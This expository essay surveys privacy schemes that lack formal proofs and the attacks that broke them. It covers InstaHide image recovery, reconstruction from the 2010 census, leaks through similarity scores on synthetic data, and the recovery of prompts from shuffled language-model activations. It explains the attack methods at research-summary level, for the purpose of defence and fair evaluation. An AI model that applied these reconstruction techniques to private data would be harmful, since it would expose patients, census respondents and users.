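Hospitals may want to train a neural network together without showing one another their patients' scans. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed *InstaHide*, which disguises the images and trains the network on the disguised versions. In its main version, InstaHide blends two private images with two to four images from a large public collection, using random weights, then flips the sign of each pixel value with probability one half. Suppose four images have the values 0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 at some pixel, with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The blend is 0.25, and InstaHide outputs either 0.25 or −0.25. It makes new random choices on each pass through the training data.

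On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on images disguised in this way were about 90% accurate, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72.0% for DP-SGD, the standard private method. Huang and colleagues argued that the scheme was secure because an attacker would have to work out which public images were in each blend. With ten million public images and two in each blend, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations. The designers of random projection had made a similar argument, that there were more unknowns than equations. Both arguments assume that the attacker has to identify everything exactly.

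Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, got around the search in four steps:

1. Ignore the signs, so that 0.25 and −0.25 both become 0.25.
2. Train a neural network on other images to judge whether two disguised images contain the same private image. Theirs was right 91% of the time.
3. Use these judgements to group the disguised images by private image.
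4. Solve for the private images that best explain each group, treating the public images as noise. The weights are mostly known, because InstaHide mixes the class labels with the same weights and releases the result.

The last step works the way averaging many noisy reports of the same number cancels most of the noise. Huang and colleagues had published a challenge of 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones, so each private image was in about 100 blends. The public images differed from blend to blend and largely averaged out. Carlini and colleagues recovered recognisable, nearly identical copies of all 100 private images in under an hour. The originals were secret, so the team checked the copies by exploiting a weakness in the random number generator of the InstaHide code. Mixing in more public images would have made the attack easier, because a blend of many images is closer to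 the bell-curve noise that step 4 assumes.

Huang and colleagues replied that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size and that the attack cannot break one disguised image in isolation. They added that in federated learning, the intended use, hospitals would share only updates to the network, not the disguised images.

The running time is an obstacle for now, but it does not guarantee privacy. The last point narrows the original claim, since their security argument had assumed an attacker who held every disguised image. They had conjectured that such an attacker would struggle even to tell which disguised images came from the same original, but the neural network in step 2 was able to identify them.

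Carlini and colleagues had a second attack that needs only one disguised copy of an image, provided the attacker has the public collection. In a test with three public images per blend, it identified all three 69% of the time. The test collection had only 9,900 images, far fewer than Huang and colleagues recommend, so the result is weaker evidence about InstaHide's strongest settings.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no way of disguising data can keep it useful for training and still hide it as completely as encryption does. For any useful disguise, some attacker can tell two datasets apart slightly better than by guessing, even if they differ in only one record. The proven advantage is only on the order of 1/n for n records, which is less than differential privacy with a moderate ε permits. The theorem therefore does not rule out schemes that keep leakage within a stated limit.

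### Swapped households in the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau used a much older technique for its 2010 tables. It swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, kept the share of swapped households secret, and published exact counts from the altered file. A reader who found only one 34-year-old Asian woman in a block, the smallest census area, could not be sure that she lived there.

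Exact counts are a weakness because a few tables can determine every record in a small block. Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows a woman of 34, a man of 34 and a man of 71. Another shows two White residents under 65 and one Asian resident over 65. The only records that fit both tables are a White woman of 34, a White man of 34 and an Asian man of 71.

The Bureau's researchers tried this on the real tables and claimed that someone with an accurate list of names and addresses could identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible, each assigning different identities to the records.

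Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had not checked how many matches chance alone would produce. They compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. If a block has 100 residents spread evenly over 90 ages and two sexes, a person invented with a random age and sex will match at least one resident on both about 43% of the time. Giving the invented person the block's most common race will often complete the match. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated this and concluded that most of the Bureau's matches would have occurred by chance.

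Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, answered both objections. Muralidhar's objection does not apply to the 70% of blocks where only one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can identify these blocks from the published data. In those blocks, 3.4 million people have a race and ethnicity that differ from the most common combination in their block. Guessing the most common combination would be wrong for all of them, but the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

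This answer is convincing for those 3.4 million people, but they make up only about 1% of the population. The objection about chance still applies to the figure of 179 million. The attacker also needs each target's address, sex and age from another source, and learns only race and ethnicity. But swapping was meant to protect the people who stand out in their block. The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, a decision that Cohen and Nissim attribute largely to the threat of reconstruction.

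### Synthetic records that pass a similarity test

Some companies train a program on real records and release artificial ones that resemble them. To show that the artificial records are private, they often measure how close each one is to the nearest training record. The data passes if the artificial records are, on the whole, no closer to the training records than a separate set of real records is.

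This kind of test can miss the worst cases. Suppose a company releases 10,000 artificial records. None exactly matches a real record, but 400 are copies of real people's records with the age changed by one year. If the test compares the distances at the 5th percentile, those 400 records, the closest 4%, barely affect the result.

Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro showed that the tests can also leak the data. Their attacker can generate artificial records and see the test scores, but has no other access to the training data. The scores are computed from the true records without added noise, so an attacker who learns that a guessed record differs from a real one in two attributes can change one attribute at a time and see whether the distance shrinks. In the paper's experiments, the attack recovered at least 78% of the unusual training records in full. Training the generator with differential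 privacy did not prevent this, because the scores still came from the true data.

### Defences tested on average records

Many researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks that leak less without the accuracy loss of DP-SGD. They usually test these defences with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data.

In 2024, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five such defences and found that the original tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Many of the tests used weak attacks that took no account of how the defence worked. They also averaged over all records. If a defence fully protects 49,950 of 50,000 people and exposes the other 50, an attacker who guesses at random about the protected people is right 50.05% of the time overall, which looks like perfect privacy. Evfimievski had raised the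 same objection to average measures in 2002.

Aerni and colleagues instead used attacks adapted to each defence and measured the leakage for the most vulnerable records. They compared each defence with DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, which added so little noise that its ε gave practically no formal guarantee. None of the five defences offered a better combination of accuracy and protection than this version.

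DP-SGD can protect people even when its ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee, because ε describes the worst case, in which the attacker sees every step of training and the data is as unfavourable as possible. A real attacker usually sees less. But a designer who relies on this is using DP-SGD as a heuristic and has to test its protection empirically.

### Shuffled values inside a language model

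People who send prompts to a language model on somebody else's computer reveal the text to the computer's operator. Cryptography can prevent this, but it makes the model thousands of times slower. Several recent schemes therefore use cryptography for only part of the calculation. For the rest, they give the computer the model's internal values in shuffled order. A model may represent each token (a word or part of a word) by 4,096 numbers, which can be arranged in an enormous number of orders, and the designers claimed that nobody could reverse the shuffling.

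In 2025, Rahul Thomas, Arka Pal and colleagues broke three of these schemes. In most language models, the internal values at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. An attacker who has a copy of the model can therefore try every possible first token, keep the one that produces the observed values, and then do the same for the second. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 6.4 million trials, while trying every possible prompt would take about 10²⁵⁵.

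Shuffling barely slows the attack down, because sorting both sets of values before comparing them removes the effect of any shuffle. Thomas and colleagues recovered prompts almost perfectly from several models. The attack requires the model's weights, which a company has if it runs an open-weight model for its customers.

The group then proposed a replacement called Cascade, which divides the tokens of a prompt among several computers so that none of them receives enough to run the attack. Cascade also gives up cryptographic guarantees for speed, and the evidence for its security is that it resisted the attacks the group tried.

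### The case for unproved methods

The designers of these schemes had good reasons for doing without a proof. On CIFAR-10, InstaHide's competitor lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for its guarantee. A hospital might reasonably decide that a diagnostic network that much less accurate would harm more patients than a leak would. Diffix's designers wanted analysts to be able to explore data without running out of privacy budget. In 2018 they also noted that the only two working deployments of differential privacy they knew of, at Google and Apple, effectively put no limit on total privacy loss.

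Saarland Informatics Campus' *Paul Francis launches first-ever anonymization bounty program* describes Diffix's approach as empirical, with high utility but "uncertainties about the anonymization properties". This description is fair, and more candid than claiming that nobody can recover the data.

Some attacks also assume more than a real attacker is likely to know. Gadotti and colleagues describe another attack on Diffix that detects whether a person is in a location dataset. It worked for 50 of 62 people, but the attacker needed each person's complete movements and about 32,000 queries per person. Francis and colleagues grade attacks by the knowledge they require, and point out that there are few reports of anyone maliciously identifying people in anonymised data. But successful attackers have little reason to report what they did, and the victims may never find out.

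In their slides on *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Diffix critics Gadotti and Rocher call alternatives to differential privacy useful but warn against relying on any single mechanism.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test needs a claim that can be refuted, such as "An attacker with these files and this much computing time cannot guess a patient's diagnosis more than 60% of the time." The claim that "breaking this is computationally hard" is too vague to test. Carlini and colleagues ask for refutable claims in place of informal security arguments.

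A test of a defence should use an attacker who knows how the defence works and adapts to it. Huang and colleagues had tested a suggested attack that tried to restore the signs InstaHide flipped, found that it fell short, and concluded that InstaHide was safe against it, but the attack that succeeded ignored the signs.

The attacker should also have generous background knowledge. Creţu and colleagues test one attacker who has similar data about other people and another who knows the whole dataset except the target's secret. The second is unrealistic, but it exposes flaws that a weaker attacker might miss. In both settings they randomise the target's secret attribute, so an attacker who ignores the released answers is right half the time. This control addresses the kind of objection that Ruggles and Van Riper raised about the census.

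It also helps to test an attack on a system whose leakage is known. Creţu and colleagues tested theirs on a simple system with Laplace noise, and at ε = 5 and ε = 10 it came close to the best possible accuracy. If an attack falls far short of the best possible accuracy on such a system, its failure against a new defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

The test has to cover everything that leaves the system, including repeated answers and any published privacy scores. The results should be reported for the most exposed people, at a low false-alarm rate, as well as on average.

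Finally, the comparison should include differentially private training tuned to the same accuracy, even if that requires a very large ε. A new method that leaks more than this baseline has no advantage that makes up for its lack of a proof.
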